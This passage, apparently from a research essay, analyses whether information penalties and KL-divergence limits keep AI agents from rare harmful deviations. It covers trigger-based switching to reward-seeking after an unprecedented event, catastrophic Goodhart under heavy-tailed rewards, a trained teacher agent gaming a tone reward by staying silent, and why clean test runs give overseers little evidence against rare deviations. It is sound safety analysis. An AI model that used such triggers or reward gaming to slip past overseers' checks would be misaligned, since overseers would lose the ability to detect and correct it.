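There is some evidence that trained agents make this trade-off. Eysenbach and colleagues took a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and sampled many states. For each state, they compared the number of bits the policy took from the observation with the observation's value, meaning how much expected future reward changed once the agent had the new information. The policy took more bits from more valuable observations. In theory, an optimal agent looks only when an observation's value exceeds the penalty for the bits it takes. The trained policy looked at every observation, though it might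 take only a few bits. The experiment covered one task, with a fairly loose budget of 10 bits per observation, and didn't select for rare states. It therefore supports the trade-off in general but provides little evidence about one-in-a-million triggers.

*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) rates agents by return per bit, counting the average number of bits an agent uses per decision. An agent can do well on that measure too by using little information on routine decisions and a lot in a few valuable moments.

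### Preparation paid for in advance

The calculation changes if the agent has to commit resources to a response before knowing whether it will need it. Economists have studied this as rational inattention, which assumes that people can process only limited information and use it where it helps most. In Sims's original version, the limit applies to mutual information, so a state's rarity cancels out much as it did above.

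Woodford (2012), in *Inattentive Valuation and Reference-Dependent Choice*, argues that a penalty on mutual information doesn't fit how people behave. In a 1977 experiment by Shaw and Shaw, a letter (E, T or V) flashed at one of eight places around a circle, and four subjects had to name it. When all places were equally likely, three of the four did about equally well everywhere. When some places became more likely, those three got better at the likely places and worse at the unlikely ones. A penalty on mutual information predicts the same accuracy at every place, even when some are more likely.

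The reason is easy to see in a smaller version by La'O (2012), in *Discussion of "Inattentive Valuation and Reference-Dependent Choice"*, with two letters and two places. Let π_i be the probability of place i, e_i the error rate there, h(e) the entropy of an answer with error rate e, and θ the price of information. The best error rates satisfy

$$\pi_i=\theta\,\pi_i\,h'(e_i),$$

and π_i cancels. Woodford charges instead for capacity, the most information the system could transmit if the places came up with whatever frequencies made the total largest. The condition becomes

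$$\pi_i=\tilde\theta\,e^{-h(e_i)}\,h'(e_i),$$

where θ̃ is the price rescaled by a factor common to both places. Now nothing cancels. Say an error costs 1, a nat costs 0.63, and 90% of letters appear at one place. Under the first condition, the error rate is 17% at both places. Under the second, it is about 8% at the common place and 40% at the rare one, where pure guessing would give 50%.

A model by Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, describes people who must write a plan today for what to do tomorrow, in either normal or unusual times. They don't know exactly what action would be best in either case. A mistake costs δ times the square of the error, and thinking about one case for κ bits cuts the variance of the error there by a factor of 2^(2κ). The total number of bits is fixed. Write p for the probability of each case and L for the expected loss from acting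 wrongly in it. If both cases get some thought, the best plan satisfies

$$p_{\text{rare}}\,L_{\text{rare}}=p_{\text{normal}}\,L_{\text{normal}}$$

The expected loss in a situation is then inversely proportional to how likely that situation is. If unusual times are a thousandth as likely as normal ones, the expected loss in unusual times is a thousand times larger. Good decisions in normal times are therefore weak evidence that the same people will decide well in unusual ones.

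The table shows their solution for a budget of 6 bits. The expected loss in normal times would be 1 with no thought.

| Odds of the rare case | Cost of a mistake, relative to normal times | Bits spent on the rare case | Expected loss, normal | Expected loss, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | Same | 0.51 | 0.0005 | 0.49 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | Same | 0 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 10,000 times | 1.34 | 0.0016 | 1,560 |

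In the second row, the rare case isn't worth using any bits on, and it wouldn't be unless mistakes there were at least 244 times as bad as normal. The stakes in the third row justify some preparation, which cuts the rare loss from 10,000 to 1,560, but that is now a million times the normal loss. With a penalty of λ per bit used, the model would give an expected loss of 0.72λ in every case worth any thought, however rare.

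Maćkowiak and Wiederholt apply the model to the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011. After an earthquake and tsunami cut the power, workers had to vent a reactor. The emergency manual had no instructions for venting without electricity, so they improvised, and a hydrogen explosion destroyed the reactor building. Company officials had reason to consider this danger, because a safety meeting they attended in 2009 had discussed an earthquake in the year 869 that sent a tsunami inland in the same region. One accident can't test the model, but the missing instructions illustrate what it means to devote zero bits to planning for a rare state.

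Limited liability, a cap on how much a decision-maker can lose, worsens preparation for rare cases. People expect to act badly in those cases, so the cap is more likely to protect them there, and their reason to prepare weakens more for rare cases than for normal ones. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt prove this for a cap that is equally generous in rare and normal cases, provided it isn't too generous compared with the uncertainty that remains.

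A training reward can contain a similar cap. Eysenbach and colleagues added a penalty of 50 per crash to their overtaking simulation because early agents often hit other cars. The penalty is the same for a scrape and a pile-up, so it gives the agent no extra reason to prepare for the pile-up.

Two other conditions reduce preparation in the model. People prepare less when each does best by acting like the others, because nobody gains much from being the only one with a plan. They also prepare less after a quiet period, because it makes the rare case seem less likely. Someone who starts with an estimate of 1% for the rare case and then sees 100 normal periods will halve that estimate.

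*Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence* (Sundaresan, 2022) describes a related model in which preparing for a state costs the same however unlikely the state is. The expected benefit is still proportional to the state's probability, so the agent completely ignores states below a certain probability. If the first unit of preparation costs 1 and would be worth 100 if the state occurred, the cut-off is 1%. Higher stakes lower the cut-off but don't remove it. Sundaresan gives the example of people not worrying about meteors hitting the Earth.

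Thinking on the spot helps make up for a lack of preparation. In Sundaresan's model, agents who can gather information late top up their knowledge to a fixed level, and if late information is easy enough to get, their lack of preparation stops mattering. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt find a weaker effect when they allow a fixed amount of late thinking, which is equivalent to starting with less uncertainty. The ratio of the rare loss to the normal loss then stays the same, as long as agents still give both states some advance thought. Late thinking can't help much when there is little time for it, as when a van is half a second from a barrier.

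### Acting specially and failing to act

If training penalizes an agent for information only when the agent uses it, a special response to a rare state adds little to the total penalty, so the agent can still learn one, including a harmful one. When the penalty applies in advance, the agent is more likely to keep to its routine even in a rare state where a different response is needed.

An agent that keeps to its routine can look perfectly predictable even when the routine has become dangerous. Suppose a bridge has collapsed and a van drives towards the gap at its usual speed. If a predictor gives routine driving a probability of 99.9999%, the van scores about 0.0000014 bits of surprise, where lower is better. A van that brakes scores 19.9 bits. Averaged over many trips, the score is slightly better for the van that doesn't brake. That van also used no information about the bridge, so a penalty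 on the bits of information an agent uses would not count against it.

A predictor that forecasts states as well as actions would register the splash, but only afterwards.

### The case for simplicity

There is a good argument that pressure towards predictability makes harmful deviations less likely. The van needs machinery to detect odd signs and machinery to turn through a barrier in response, and a simpler policy might have neither. Premakumar and colleagues' classifiers did become simpler when they learned to predict themselves.

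The compressed policies in Robust Predictable Control also use fewer of the numbers in their internal code. On HalfCheetah, an uncompressed policy used all 50 numbers, one limited to 10 bits used ten, and one limited to 0.3 bits used two. It is hard to fit many special cases into two numbers. However, Eysenbach and colleagues measured usage on randomly sampled states, where a number that mattered only once in a million states would look unused.

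Compressed policies were also harder to disrupt, because they depend on fewer details that an attacker can exploit. In tests on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, an adversary chose small disturbances to make the policy perform as badly as possible. Agents that used 3 bits or more ended up on their backs, while those that used fewer stayed upright. Compressed agents also coped better when the researchers made the robot heavier or the ground more slippery.

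Compressed drivers also avoid risky situations, which lowers ε. This helps with common risks such as overtaking, but the incentive to avoid rare ones is weak. If a road has the odd signs on one trip in a million, avoiding it saves the van 0.00002λ per trip, and almost any shortcut is worth more than that. If the signs were there on one trip in ten, the special response would require about 0.5 bits per trip on average, and the van would have some reason to take another road.

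Pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, gives more direct evidence of what a smaller network loses. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019), removing half the weights of an image classifier lowered its accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but the change in accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes differed significantly from the overall change. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy was 72.6% and the number of such classes was 637. The losses were concentrated in fewer classes than the gains, and the pruned networks did worse on unusual examples.

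In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) studied how pruning affects the recognition of rare conditions in chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. In the X-ray data, the most common label had 507 times as many training images as the rarest. With all four pruning methods tested, performance generally fell earlier and further on rarer conditions. They suggest that networks learn common conditions in several overlapping ways but recognize a rare one through only a few connections, which pruning can easily remove.

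Pruning differs from training for predictability, and these networks are classifiers, not agents, but the results support the claim that simplification removes machinery for rare cases. They also show that it removes useful machinery along with harmful machinery. A smaller network may lose the ability to turn through a barrier at odd signs, but also the ability to recognise a rare disease or a missing bridge. Hooker and colleagues also found that heavily pruned networks were more sensitive to corrupted images, the opposite of what happened with compressed policies. This is probably because a limit on information makes a policy ignore details of its input, while pruning damages the network that processes them.

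### Charging per use or per line

These results fit together once one asks what the agent is paying for. A charge per use applies when the agent makes the special response. A charge per line applies to the length of the policy's description, as if someone had to write the policy out as a program and pay for every line, including the ones that almost never run. If a special case adds ℓ bits to the description at a price of μ per bit, it changes the objective by

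$$\varepsilon\Delta-\mu\ell$$

Here ε multiplies only the gain. Suppose the extra lines add a total penalty of 0.0001. A habit that the van uses on every trip is worth having if it gains more than 0.0001. A response used once in a million trips must gain more than 100, and one used once in a billion must gain more than 100,000. With a penalty per use at λ = 0.01, the last two thresholds would be 0.21 and 0.31.

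*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) describes the same effect in models of text. When the frequencies of events follow a power law (a few events are very common and many are rare), each increase in the limit on model complexity lets the best model encode another set of rarer events. Lowering the limit should then make the best model drop the rarest events first.

The simplicity argument is therefore strong when training penalises each line of a policy, and weak when it penalises a line only each time it is used. Robust Predictable Control applies a penalty per use. Predictability-Aware RL applies no penalty to a deterministic response in a deterministic world, so any gain from a rare deviation is enough to favour it. The self-prediction training used by Premakumar and colleagues seems closer to a penalty per line, because it lowered the network's effective number of parameters.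 All networks have a limited size, so every trained agent is under some pressure of this kind.

Even a penalty on each line doesn't reliably remove high-stakes deviations, because a special case can be short. "If the date is after 1 March, delete the files" adds very little description to an agent that already reads dates and deletes files. A policy can also deviate in rare states without listing any special cases. A compact program that works out the most rewarding action in every state needs no extra line for the odd signs, and it will turn through the barrier if that earns the most reward. Strong enough pressure for brevity could favour such a program over a long list of safe habits.

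### States that training hardly visits

All of these calculations assume the agent has found the best policy for its objective. Real training improves behaviour using sampled trajectories, and a rare state contributes in proportion to ε. Eysenbach and colleagues trained most of their agents for 3 million steps. At 1,000 steps per trajectory, that makes 3,000 trajectories, and the chance that any of them contains a one-in-a-million trigger is 0.3%. In the other 99.7% of training runs, the agent neither receives Δ nor incurs λb in the trigger state. Its behaviour at the odd signs then depends on how the network generalises from other states.

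Maćkowiak and Wiederholt model a simple version of this problem, in which the best action in unusual times is correlated with the best action in normal times, so thinking about one also helps with the other. The benefit is small unless the correlation is strong. Perfect knowledge of the best normal action removes only a quarter of the variance in the best action for unusual times if the correlation is 0.5, and 81% if it is 0.9. In their view, the staff of a nuclear plant learned little about venting a reactor without power from running the plant well on ordinary days.

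The robot tests with extra weight and slippery ground are probably cases of strong correlation, since a heavier robot still has to walk in much the same way. At a collapsed bridge, however, the correct action is close to the opposite of the usual one. A policy that extends its routine smoothly to new states will do well in the robot tests but badly at the bridge.

Compression may also affect which familiar situation an agent mistakes a strange one for. A van with a very coarse internal code can tell only a few situations apart, so it must treat the odd signs as one of them. It stops if the signs get the same code as "road closed", but if they get the same code as "lane shifts left", it may turn into the barrier, and the turn may not be unusual according to its latent model.

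## Does a limit on average divergence from a trusted policy prevent rare deviations?

Another way to make an agent predictable is to penalise it for moving away from a policy that people already trust. Developers often train language models this way. A language model writes one token at a time, so its policy is the probabilities it gives to each possible next token, and a trajectory is a whole response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the responses they prefer. Further training then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly.

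A reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained only to maximise the score may learn to write whatever triggers them. Developers therefore usually charge for divergence from a reference policy, which is often the same model before this stage of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

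Here x is the prompt, y is the response, r is the score and β is the penalty per nat of divergence. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, add that it helps keep the model from drifting away from natural language or forgetting what it learned earlier.

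### An average over ordinary responses

The penalty is an average-case predictability constraint, with the reference policy as the predictor. The extra surprisal of a sampled response is the log-probability of each token under the trained policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy, summed over the response. KL divergence is the mean extra surprisal over responses sampled from the trained policy.

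As with the earlier averages, a rare response adds its extra surprisal multiplied by its frequency. If the reference policy produces a certain response once in a trillion times and training raises that to once in a million, the divergence rises by about 0.000013 nats.

A limit on divergence does exclude something. Suppose the reference policy produces some type of response with probability q, and the divergence is at most C nats. Sorting all responses into "this type" and "everything else" can't increase the divergence, and it follows that the trained policy's probability of this type is at most

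$$\frac{C+0.69}{\ln(1/q)}$$

With C = 20 nats and q at one in a trillion, the model's probability of giving the response can be as high as 75%. If q is e^−1340, about as improbable as the strangest text in the experiments below, the upper limit is 1.5%. Holding the one-in-a-trillion response to one in a million would require a C of about 0.000013 nats. A realistic budget can therefore stop a model from doing extremely improbable things regularly, but still allows it to do them occasionally.

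In practice, training estimates the divergence from samples. With batches of 256 responses, a one-in-a-million deviation appears in about one batch in 3,900, and the penalty doesn't register it in the others. Shah and colleagues found a more basic fault in some training code, which adds the simplest estimator directly to the training loss. The estimator's effect on the model then averages out to zero. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes that developers also clip the estimate, which adds another error. A clip that caps the estimate for very improbable text would weaken the penalty most on a rare deviation.

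The penalty also doesn't remove deviations that the reference policy already has. If that policy drives through the barrier once in a million trips, an agent that copies it has a divergence of zero. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that, once training with a KL penalty is near its optimum, making bad outputs less likely must lower average return. Here the drop would be tiny, because an agent that never crashes and otherwise copies the reference policy diverges from it by only 0.000001 nats.

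### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

As with the penalty for information, a deviation is worthwhile when its gain in reward exceeds its penalty per use (here β times the extra surprisal), however rare it is. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the case where that gain has no upper limit.

Their answer depends on how the reference policy's rewards are distributed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike the normal distribution. The theorem is that if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any budget δ > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a divergence below δ.

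To prove it, they choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold as they were. Rewards above t now contribute at least c to the average. If Q(t) is the reference policy's probability of exceeding t, the divergence in the limit is at most

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{Q(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, ln(1/Q(t)) grows more slowly than t, so this shrinks to zero as t increases, while the average reward stays near c or above.

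For example, if Q(t) is 1/t³ for t above 1, the original average reward is 1.5. With a threshold of a billion and c = 1,000, the new policy's reward exceeds the threshold in one in a million responses. Its average reward is about 1,500, a thousand times the original, and its divergence is 0.000047 nats. The extreme responses are as rare as the deviation in the running example, but here producing them greatly increases the objective.

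If Q(t) were e^(−t) instead, the same change would produce a divergence of about 1,000 nats, because the reference policy would almost never exceed a billion. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails (any that aren't heavy), a limit on divergence limits the gain in average reward, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

The theorem about distributions of reward also applies to language models because the model's choice of token fully determines the next state, and the reward depends only on the finished text. For any distribution over responses, there is therefore a policy that produces it. The construction multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so the divergence between the policies is no larger than the divergence between their reward distributions.

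Suppose the reward is U = V + X, where V is what people actually want and X is the reward model's error. If V is light-tailed, a small divergence keeps its average near the reference policy's level, even while the average of U goes to infinity. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The catastrophe here is only that training fails to improve V. But an earlier forum post on the same results, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, adds that if V is also heavy-tailed, which is what an overseer worried about rare disasters fears, its average could go to minus infinity.

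The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. With heavy-tailed rewards the objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case V might grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on divergence. They argue that once the reward is large, the best way for a policy to increase it further within the cap is to make its rare errors more extreme and let ordinary quality decline.

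A reader of the forum post objected that a model could learn such a policy only if some of the extreme responses came up in training, and that rewards large enough to matter when they are that rare would be easy to spot as outliers. The post had said it might be "impossible" to distinguish this policy from the reference policy by its actions, and its author changed the word to "difficult". The objection is good against ordinary training, but it fails if a model can work out how to get an extreme reward that it has never received. The same reader called that a more specific and speculative story.

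### When errors are light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues also have a positive result. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the average V under the best policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

As in the previous section, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor, here e^(U/β). Since U = V + X, that factor is e^(V/β) times e^(X/β), so training raises V and X separately and some of the gain is real. Suppose V and X are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 3. A budget of 10 nats raises V by 1.4 and X by 12.7. Most of the extra score is error, but the responses do get better. (The tails have to be thinner than every exponential. With rewards that have exactly exponential tails, the objective has no maximum once β is small enough.)

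The most important condition is that the error X is independent of the true quality V, and Kwa and colleagues think this fails in practice. In their example, V is normally distributed, and X has a standard deviation of 2 when V is within 1 of its average and is zero otherwise. Only mediocre responses can then have large errors, so selecting for higher and higher rewards eventually selects mediocre responses, and the average V returns to where it started. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023, true quality fell when training went too far, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this kind of dependence was the reason.

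### Testing the tails of reward models

To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, then 16,000 shorter sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random text looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The Llama result matters more because Llama is a much more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

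Samples give little information about the far end of a distribution, so the paper also reports an adversarial search that repeatedly changes tokens to raise the score. The best sequence found scored 2.24, and Llama's log-probability for it was about −1,340 nats. A policy that produced that sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a divergence of 0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6) = 13.35 nats and an average score about 0.026 higher than Llama's. The paper's subtraction, as printed, gives 0.019, probably because of a sign error, but the gain is tiny either way. With the same divergence, a policy could instead give only responses from the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's.

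This result is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those reward models, but it doesn't show that a small divergence rules out the strange sequence. If the sequence appeared once in a million responses, it would add only 0.0013 nats to the divergence. The penalty discourages the sequence unless β is below about 0.002, because each use adds about 2.6 to the score and about 1,326β to the penalty. The penalty therefore deters deviations that gain little reward for the divergence they add, but an overseer who sees only the size of the divergence can't tell whether it includes a well-rewarded deviation.

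There are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so the search could have missed higher scores. Future rewards may also have heavier tails. According to the forum post, financial returns are heavy-tailed, and agents exploiting a bug in a physics simulator often reach values thousands of times the normal ones. The post also gives the hypothetical example of an agent trained to maximise expected wealth, whose best policy might include a tiny chance of hacking its own bank account. A ceiling on the reward prevents the problem, but a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

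Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the heavy-tailed case directly in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They agree that open reward models usually look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they made the tails heavy by raising scores to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping the sign. At the power 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. This leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but makes the extreme scores dominate. They then trained a small language model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) for up to 1,500 steps with a KL penalty, and judged true quality with a stronger reward model that was not used in training.

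With the original scores, the training score and judged quality did not clearly conflict. With the heavy-tailed scores, the training score kept rising as the model diverged, while judged quality rose at first and then collapsed. Penalties stricter than KL avoided the collapse. The same pattern appeared when the model being trained could exploit real flaws in a reward model, which produced heavier tails without any artificial transformation.

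This is good evidence that a KL penalty protects poorly against heavy-tailed rewards. But Zhang and colleagues saw a general decline in quality, whereas the policy in the theorem behaves normally on nearly every response. They checked quality on 128 prompts at a time, and a one-in-a-million deviation would almost never appear in a check that small. Measuring average quality wouldn't reveal such a policy, so this experiment can't settle whether training produces it.

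### When the trusted policy is only a prediction

So far the reference policy has been trustworthy. For a language model, the reference policy is a network trained to predict what people write, and trusting those people doesn't automatically justify trusting the network. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a two-outcome example.

Suppose the van's trusted human driver never drives through barriers. A network that imitates the driver can't rule this out, so it gives driving through a barrier a probability of one in a million. The agent copies the network exactly. The divergence from the driver to the imitator is about 0.000001 nats, and the divergence from the agent to the imitator is zero. The divergence from the agent to the driver is infinite, because the agent sometimes drives through a barrier and the driver never does.

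The problem arises because training an imitator minimises divergence in one direction, from the person to the imitator. This heavily penalises giving low probability to what the person does, but adds almost no penalty for giving some probability to things the person never does. A reward-seeking agent can then exploit that leftover probability. It could drive through a barrier on one trip in 100 with a divergence of 0.08 nats from the imitator, and on every trip with a divergence of 13.8 nats.

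Cohen and colleagues prove that, in new situations, more training data does not make an ideal imitator's leftover probability small enough to ignore. Their imitator is a Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses are programs, covering every computable way the person might behave. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits. Programs that predict the person's actions well gain weight, and the imitator's forecast is the weighted average of the programs' forecasts.

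For any event E that has never happened, such as the first appearance of a particular sign, each program that fits the driver's record has a variant that follows it until E happens and then switches to a policy that seeks the highest reward. The variant is longer by Δ bits, which cover the descriptions of E and of the reward, plus the code for switching. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original program.

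Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so each observation scales both weights by the same factor and their ratio stays fixed. The same holds for every program on the list, so when E first happens, the switching programs together have at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the total weight. From then on, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. An agent that switches to that policy therefore diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits in total over all its remaining actions.

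If Δ is 30 bits, the switch adds at most 20.8 nats of divergence, whether the imitator learned from a thousand trips or a billion. The 30 is only an illustration; the true figure depends on the programming language, and the part of it that encodes the reward the agent is aiming for is hard to interpret. The reward-seeking policy can be short for the same reason as the compact planning program in the previous section.

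As data accumulates, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. For example, "the trillionth step" takes three words to describe but a very long time to arrive. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

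Their theorem measures the divergence under whichever observations make it largest, so the result doesn't rely on E's rarity lowering the divergence. With an ordinary average, an event that occurred in one trajectory per million would reduce the 30 bits to 0.00003. The agent could also imitate the trusted policy perfectly until E and use all of its permitted divergence afterwards.

### The teacher who says nothing

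Cohen and colleagues then tried a version of this with a language model, Mixtral. Mixtral wrote the student's side of a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. The agent earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. Each conversation was 256 tokens long. The reference policy was Mixtral playing the teacher without extra training.

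They first tried the usual constant penalty per nat of divergence. When the penalty was low, the agent ignored it once it had found a profitable strategy, and when it was high, the agent never learned anything. They then switched to a hard limit on the total divergence over a whole conversation, built into the network so that the agent couldn't exceed it. They did three runs with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little.

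With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing back, and an empty reply counts as neutral in tone, which gives a reward of 0.5. The agent also stopped leaving blank lines between turns, so more replies fitted into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it couldn't change the spacing or ensure that the replies stayed empty, but it used nearly all of the 10 nats on the same strategy and had moderate success.

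Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Mixtral assigns a low probability to a teacher's first empty message, but after several it assigns a high probability to another, so further silence adds almost nothing to the divergence. A limit of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the reference policy would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data had a teacher who repeatedly said nothing while a student wrote things like "I didn't want to bother you", though this is an educated guess because nobody counted such conversations. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from that of real people than from Mixtral's model of them.

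They also had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare transcripts in pairs.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

A larger divergence budget made the teacher both worse and simpler, which is a problem for treating predictability as a sign of safety. Average surprisal includes the entropy of the behaviour as well as its divergence from the trusted policy, and a teacher that is nearly always silent has almost no entropy. Under Mixtral, such a teacher's total surprisal would be little more than the 20-nat budget. If Mixtral's own teaching averaged 1 nat per token, 200 tokens of it would total 200 nats, so the silent teacher would score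 about ten times better.

The experiment confirms that a small divergence is enough for an agent to redirect an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. It doesn't test the whole theorem, because the agent had no unprecedented event to wait for, and silence is simple in itself rather than because it comes from a compact search for reward. The bad behaviour was also common, so anyone reading a few transcripts would have noticed it.

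### Total budgets and per-token budgets

Developers often report divergence per token, which can look reassuringly small. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that the divergence over a whole response equals the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens. The silent teacher's 20 nats over 256 tokens average about 0.08 nats per token. A limit set at that rate would allow about 780 nats over a response of 10,000 tokens.

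Cohen and colleagues tested the effect of conversation length by training their agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same limits on total divergence, which halved the divergence per token. The teacher sent empty messages about as often as before with a limit of 10 nats, and more often with a limit of 20. The agent has to diverge only once to establish the pattern, and a longer conversation gives it more time to benefit. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think in terms of total divergence.

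Beneficial training can also work through changes to a small share of tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The next-token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions after one method, and at more than 83% after another, DAPO, which has no KL penalty. Yet putting a small share of the trained model's token choices into the original model's answers recovered the performance gain, and the reverse substitution eliminated it. On average, the changes were largest near the start of an answer, where a model settles on its approach. These changes improved performance, but the average change over tokens would be just as small if the few altered tokens had led to bad outcomes.

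Small changes at every step can also add up. Suppose the reference policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of swerving off the road at each of a trip's 1,200 steps, and training raises this to one in 100,000. The van now leaves the road on 1.2% of trips, though the divergence is 0.00008 nats per step and about 0.1 nats per trip.

How developers compute the penalty also matters. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that when the penalty applies to the whole sequence, each token is penalised for all the divergence that follows it, while the token-level version penalises a token only for its own divergence. The token-level version therefore doesn't discourage a model from taking a harmless-looking first step towards a state in which it will behave very differently.

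In the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, one participant suggests that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to constrain long-term plans. This is an intuition, but the arithmetic supports it. If the reference policy would choose a certain bad plan once in a thousand times, choosing it every time adds 6.9 nats of divergence, and carrying it out in fluent, ordinary prose adds almost nothing more.

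### The case for KL

If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, any policy with finite KL divergence from it must also give that action zero probability.

Total variation distance, the obvious alternative, lacks this property. It limits how much probability an agent can move, but not which actions the agent can move it to. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the trusted person. With a limit of 1%, an agent could move 1% of its probability to the most rewarding action available, even if the person would never take it. Giving any probability to an action the person would never take would make the KL divergence infinite.

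For language models, though, the guarantee rules out very little. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that these models usually give every token in the vocabulary some probability, even if whole sequences are astronomically unlikely. The strange text from the adversarial search, for example, had a nonzero probability of about e^(−1340). The guarantee would need a reference policy that could safely give some actions zero probability. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical one.

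The Bayesian result is also an idealisation, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. No computer can run their imitator, because it weighs every possible program. A real network might assign far less probability to "behave normally until E, then switch". It might also assign far more to some other odd behaviour, since its errors in new situations don't follow a known rule. They treat the ideal imitator as an extreme case of careful, open-minded prediction. Their result undermines the hope that better prediction alone would make the reference policy safe, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many nats of divergence such a switch would require in any actual model.

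## What does a self-predictability score tell an overseer?

Suppose an overseer has to use a test report to decide whether the delivery vans are safe. The report records 10,000 trips without a deviation and a low average surprisal under the vans' own predictor. It is useful to the extent that a safe van would be more likely to produce these results than an unsafe one. Statisticians call the ratio of those two probabilities the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the results are equally likely from either kind of van and should not change the overseer's estimate of whether the vans are safe.

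A van that never deviates will always complete the 10,000-trip test without a deviation, while a van that deviates once in a million trips will do so with probability 0.999999^10,000, or 0.990. A test with no deviations therefore favours the safe van by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.990, or 1.01. An overseer who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the test should now put the probability that the van is safe at 50.25%. This lowers the expected number of crashes in 100 million trips from 50 to 49.75.

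| Rate of deviation | Factor by which a clean test of 10,000 trips favours "never deviates" | Expected deviations in 100 million trips |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 22,000 | 100,000 |
| One in 10,000 | 2.7 | 10,000 |
| One in 100,000 | 1.11 | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 1.01 | 100 |

So the test provides strong evidence against common deviations but almost none against rare ones, with the transition at around one expected deviation per test.

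Scoring the trips by surprisal instead of counting deviations doesn't help. Over 10,000 uneventful trips, a predictor that gives a deviation one chance in a million has a total surprisal only 0.0144 bits higher than one that gives it no chance, and 2^0.0144 is 1.01 again. (The difference between two predictors' total surprisals is always the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them.)

### The rule of three

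An overseer may prefer an upper limit on the rate to a comparison between two guesses. The usual method asks how high the rate could be before a clean test became an unlikely piece of luck. With a 5% cut-off and n independent trials, the limit satisfies

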